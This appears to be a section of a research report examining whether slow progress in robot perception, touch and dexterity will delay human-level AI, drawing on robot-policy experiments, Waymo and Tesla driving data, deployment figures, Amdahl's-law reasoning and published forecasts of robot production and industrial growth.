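On the table-top tasks, using a model 276 times larger helped slightly more than using five times the data. In the unfamiliar kitchens, the larger model helped much less than using about three times the data, and models with between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters performed almost the same. The largest model also came from a different developer and received more image tokens, so size may not explain all of its advantage.

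Yu and colleagues then had a real robot plug in a phone charger. It succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with the small model and 9 of 10 with the largest. With a third model, which was small but already trained on a lot of robot data, it succeeded in 8 of 10. The robot training helped almost as much as using the largest model, and the difference of one attempt in ten could be due to chance.

The best evidence for the compute explanation comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI didn't build to control robots. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that Astra completed 49 of 50 simulated attempts at simple tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects. The best of three models trained on robot data completed 18. On ten tasks with simulated human-like hands, however, Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100, while a specialised robot model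 scored 44.2. Together they scored 61.6, with Astra correcting or replacing only 12% of the movements. Astra was good at noticing that an object had fallen and deciding what to do next, but bad at coordinating fingers.

It was also far too slow. One 30-second test of walking took 250 decisions at about 40 seconds each, or almost three hours, and the simulation had to be paused while the model reasoned. Computing power is therefore a real limit, because the largest models are hard to run fast enough. Moravec was concerned with a different limit, which was how much computing power a robot could carry. Yu and colleagues partly reduced the delay by skipping the written reasoning. In the kitchen test, their largest model needed about a fifth of a second per sequence of movements, running on four data-centre chips.

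*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes Astra folding a T-shirt and stacking towels with real robot arms. Astra succeeded on its only attempt at each task, but a robot that fails half the time would have a 50% chance of doing the same on either one.

For tasks like inserting a plug, touch pads are a cheap improvement that many robots still lack. Once a robot has them, experiments mostly suggest that data is the next constraint, though the knowledge in large general models reduces how much data the robot needs. Nobody has yet combined all three in the same robot and measured how much an extra million dollars spent on each would improve its performance.

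### Waymo and Tesla

Driverless cars look like a natural experiment on sensors. Waymo's newest cars have 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars (which measure distance by timing reflections of laser light). Tesla stopped fitting radar to most of its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras, arguing that people drive by sight, so cars can too. Since 2024, its software has largely been a single neural network that learns to turn video directly into steering and braking.

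So far Waymo is well ahead. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and in February 2026 it was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. By October 2025 the service had driven about 250,000 miles, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without the employee.

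The safety evidence is also much better for Waymo. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The distance was too short to compare deaths. American drivers kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to kill fewer than one over that distance. Tesla has published no comparable study of its taxis.

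In October 2024 the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Lidar and radar supply their own light or radio waves, so glare affects them less than cameras.

But the two companies differ in much more than sensors:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
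| Where it operates | Areas it has mapped in detail | Almost any road, with a driver supervising |
| Software | Learned models combined with conventional engineering | Mostly one learned network |
| Source of data | Its own fleet of a few thousand cars | Millions of customers' cars |
| Cost of equipment | High, spread over a taxi's working life | Low enough for a family car |

Waymo's lead over Tesla could come from its maps, its engineering or its narrower ambitions. Goldberg credits its mixture of learning and conventional engineering. The lead is evidence against the view that whoever has the most data wins, because Tesla's customers had driven more than 6 billion miles with its software by late 2025, almost 50 times Waymo's driverless total.

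The test proposed in the first section, in which a person operates the machine through its own sensors, supports Tesla's reliance on cameras. Since 2024, the German company Vay has delivered rental cars in Las Vegas using remote drivers who see the road only through cameras. If people can drive this way, cameras supply enough information for ordinary city driving, and a camera-only car is held back by its ability to interpret that information. Extra sensors may still help by making up for the car's weaker perception.

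Waymo's mistakes also suggest that good sensors aren't enough. In December 2025 it recalled its software after cars in Austin illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. The cars have four lidars each and can hardly have missed the buses, but they failed to respond correctly to what their sensors detected. The same thing happened when Waymo cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut that month. A cleaner test of how much sensors matter would be to remove the lidar from Waymo's cars, retrain the software and change nothing else. Even that would reveal little about robot hands, because cars are meant to avoid objects rather than handle them.

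### What robots do reliably in 2026

Laboratory success rates of 50% to 80% are useful for comparing methods but are far below what an employer needs. According to The Robot Report, Generalist believes some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be worth automating. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a job. A ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time if each step works 99% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each step works 90% of the time.

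Parcel sorting meets that standard. Ambi's machines have sorted 100 million parcels in 200,000 hours, or about 500 an hour, according to a seminar announcement from MIT LIDS, a research laboratory. Goldberg reports that each machine drops a parcel a few times an hour. Three drops an hour would mean a success rate of 99.4%, and a person deals with the rest. The parcels vary, but the job and the surroundings hardly do. Most of the 4.7 million industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics counted in the world's factories in 2024 also do jobs that hardly vary, such as welding, painting and moving parts, in places built to suit them.

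Humanoids have begun to do real work of a similar kind. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. In the same month, Agility Robotics reported that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. Both companies were describing their own products and neither showed that its robots were profitable, so the reports don't disprove Brooks's ten-year forecast. According to Stanford University's review, some humanoids are ready for simple assembly and inspection, but there are major technical obstacles to using them among the public.

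Figure's robots broke down most often in the forearm, which packs motors and wiring for the wrist and hand into a small space. Brooks similarly complains that no one has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for factory use. Most working robots still grip with two flat jaws or a suction cup. More data, compute or touch sensors won't remove this hardware limit.

Homes remain the hardest place for robots to work. Robots have vacuumed floors and mowed lawns there for more than twenty years, but no company has published figures from ordinary homes for a robot that tidies, cooks and cleans without a person helping remotely. Driverless taxis are still the closest thing to a general-purpose robot that the public can use every day.

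## If sensing lags, does human-level AI come later?

Robots handle objects far less well than AI systems write code, and that gap may last for years. It could delay human-level AI, or its effects, in three ways. If the target includes physical work, no machine will meet it until robots can do that work. If thinking depends on good senses, poor perception will also delay AI that can do research and office work. And even a machine that thinks as well as any person might not have much effect on the world until experiments are run, measurements are taken and factories are built.

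### When the target includes physical work

If machines matched people at desk work in 2030 and at manual work in 2042, AGI defined by non-physical work would arrive in 2030 and HLMI in 2042. HLMI would come later because its definition includes manual work, so forecasters can only disagree about the length of the delay.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate whether slow progress in sensing would delay the most demanding target, a self-sufficient AI population. Cotra thinks such a population will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

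Much of their disagreement is about whether software or hardware is holding back today's humanoid robots. Cotra leans towards software, in which case a smarter AI could put existing robots to use. Lee thinks the hands are inadequate and the machines wear out too fast. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying, however good its software. Six years ago he saw Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doubts they needed a major hardware breakthrough.

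Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Simple arithmetic supports him. If companies make 10,000 humanoids this year, a figure Cotra uses, and double production every year, then after n years they will have made

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) robots

At that rate, the total reaches 100 million robots in a little over 13 years and a billion in almost 17. After ten years it is only about 10 million, so Cotra's forecast requires either faster growth or an AI population that can manage with fewer robots. She also allows for a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research that leads to tiny self-copying machines.

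*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) predicts that the delay would be much shorter. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He doesn't think hardware is the obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch.

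These cases resemble the test in the first section, in which a person operates the machine through its own sensors. They show that a good mind can do skilled work with poor hands, but not how fast. The woman with numb fingertips in Roland Johansson's video took about four times as long as usual to light a match. A robot that slow may still be a good investment if it lasts long enough. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. At a quarter of the speed, it would take five and a half months. Wear, as in Lee's elbow motor, is therefore a bigger problem for Binder's argument than missing touch sensors.

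### Does thinking need better senses?

Mathematics needs hardly any perception, as the proofs of 2026 show. AI research needs a little more, since a researcher has to read charts and navigate a screen, but current models can do both. Lifland and colleagues can therefore expect automated AI researchers in 2027 without assuming that robots will improve first.

It is less clear whether lagging sensing would delay AI that can do office work. Under LEAP's definition, AGI can fail a tenth of the tasks in each desk job but must cover every such job, so a single occupation that depends on fine visual judgement could delay it.

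Laboratory science depends much more on the physical world. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett review 14 tasks that the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists. They judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of them, such as writing grant applications, and for only one of the five most important. They conclude that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research.

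Their count overstates the role of the senses, because the other eight tasks don't all need eyes or hands. Planning and directing a study, for example, is listed because it takes coordination and persistence. Perhaps four of the eight clearly involve physical work: handling toxic materials, testing the effects of drugs and microorganisms, preparing tissue samples, and operating equipment such as electron microscopes. The conclusion also fits medical research better than AI research. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic came before any wave of automation in ordinary jobs.

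Working in person doesn't necessarily require fine perception either. Erdil points out that teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but that their jobs don't require much perception or dexterity.

### The speed limit

Suppose a research project takes ten months, of which seven go on thinking and writing and three on laboratory measurements. A machine that did the thinking instantly would still leave three months of measurements, so the project would go 3.3 times as fast and no faster. In general, if a share p of the work speeds up s times and the rest doesn't change, then

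total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If p is 70%, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 2.7 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it just under 3.3 times as fast. However large s becomes, the project's overall speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − p).

If all 14 of the medical scientist's tasks took equal time and AI could speed up only Epoch AI's six, the ceiling on the overall speedup would be 14 / 8, or 1.75. If AI could speed up all but the four physical tasks, the ceiling would be 14 / 4, or 3.5. The ceiling therefore differs by a factor of two depending on which tasks are judged to need hands.

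The formula also assumes that extra thinking can't make up for missing measurements. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra thinking is useless without more measurements. The speed-limit formula is what their standard equation gives at 0.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling at all. With 30% of the work untouched, the total speed-up is:

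| Speed-up of the other 70% | Elasticity 0.5 (the formula) | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 8.6 | 25 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 17 | No limit |

A modest difference in elasticity has little effect while AI is ten times as fast as people, but the effect becomes very large as AI gets faster. Early measurements will therefore be of little use for estimating the eventual ceiling.

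Epoch AI applies this to AI research, where the slow input is computing power for experiments. It argues that at an elasticity of 0.7, progress from better software alone would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Developers would then need more chips, which take physical work to make. But the 0.7 figure is an estimate for manufacturing, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows of no good estimate for AI research.

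The acceleration at Anthropic is weak evidence against the lowest elasticities. Suppose researchers' labour and experiments matter equally, experiment compute hasn't changed, and algorithms are now improving 2.5 times as fast, the middle of Cotra's range. An elasticity of 0.5 would rule this out, because it would cap the speed-up at 2 times. An elasticity of 1 would require about 6 times as much effective labour, and 0.7 would require between 11 and 12 times, close to the uplift of 12 that Anthropic staff informally report. This doesn't clearly favour 0.7 over 1, because Cotra's allowance for discoveries getting harder raises the labour required in every case, and would bring the requirement for an elasticity of 1 close to the reported figure too.

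### When the remaining work can change

The formula treats the untouched share as fixed, but people can often shrink it by redesigning the work. Factory work requires dexterity partly because engineers designed factories for workers with hands. Binder expects robots to have tools mounted directly on their arms, which would remove the need to grip a drill and pull its trigger. Similarly, a better researcher might run one decisive experiment instead of ten.

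Running slow work in parallel also helps. If each project needs three months of measurements, one laboratory can finish four projects a year and ten laboratories can finish forty. Each project still takes at least three months, though, and extra laboratories don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* applies a similar argument to software, warning that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even after AI automates research.

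People whose jobs AI has automated could provide some of the extra labour. If humans still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold (the formula's ceiling, 1 / 0.05) before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to the remaining task. Lee objects that the remaining work is spread across many places. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the last 1%, and logging, cable repair and thousands of other trades have similar gaps. He thinks an AI-run civilisation would need tens of millions of people, far more than the thousands Cotra has in mind.

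Simulation can replace measurements altogether where scientists know the rules well enough to program them. But it works much less well for handling objects, the ability that lags most, than for walking.

### Can software run ahead and then fix robotics?

People who expect software to advance faster than robotics usually think it will then help robotics catch up. Erdil offers one reason it could. He estimates that the largest AI models use more computation in training than a human brain performs by about age 30, and far more data, yet people learn many things better. The brain must therefore have better learning methods for some tasks. If automated researchers found similar methods, robots would need fewer recordings of touch. The researchers would still have to test the methods on real robots, which can't run a thousand times faster than real time.

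Lee doubts that intelligence alone can replace practical knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much depends on settings that only particular technicians know. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating those jobs is profitable, or that a more capable AI will work it out by trial and error. Both approaches take time on a factory floor and depend on cameras and other sensors to record what happens.

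A lack of robots need not stop AI from affecting physical work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, expect AI to direct human workers before it replaces them. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch and advise them in real time. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar guess that this could double each worker's output, that better-run organisations could triple the result, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again:

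2 × 3 × 2 = 12

They round this to about 10. The estimate assumes that good instructions can bring most workers close to the standard of the best, although workers also differ in strength and practised skill. People might also refuse to work that way, as Lee hopes they would. But the scheme needs no robot hands or artificial skin, because it relies on the workers' hands and sense of touch. The phones would also provide recordings of manual work, which robot developers lack, though they wouldn't record the forces involved.

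Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over physical work later and more slowly than AI takes over mental work. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of robots. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) makes the same point about a world where robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, but Davidson and Hadshar think the next doublings might take about a year each with plentiful AI labour and robots building robots.

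Those doublings should also speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Based on comparisons with other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, the first three doublings would last three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years.

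Binder reaches a similar starting speed in a different way. He used US government tables that record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and calculated how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. The transition would start more slowly, because there are few robots or machine tools to begin with. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

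Binder's economy can grow without new ideas by making more copies of machines that already work. That may partly explain why Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. But the calculation assumes an AI that can already do physical work through robots, so it can't show how long poor robot hands or missing touch data would delay that ability.

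Epoch AI expects the wait to matter more, because it thinks research accounts for a small part of economic growth. By its estimate, spending on research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. Investment in equipment and buildings accounts for about half, and better management and learning on the job account for much of the rest. An AI confined to research would not contribute to most of that growth.

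### What LEAP's panellists expect by 2040

In its spring 2026 wave, LEAP asked panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights don't include the answers, so they don't show how often panellists named the physical world as a factor. The definition of AGI includes no physical tasks, so clumsy robots couldn't directly block it, but shortages of chips, electricity or sensory training data could.

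In the same wave, experts estimated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 24% chance to an impact comparable to agriculture's and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans. The total, 35%, is higher than the roughly 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Some panellists therefore seem to expect enormous effects from AI that can't yet do every desk job, let alone every manual one. The comparison is loose because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, and a few very confident experts can raise an average without moving a median.
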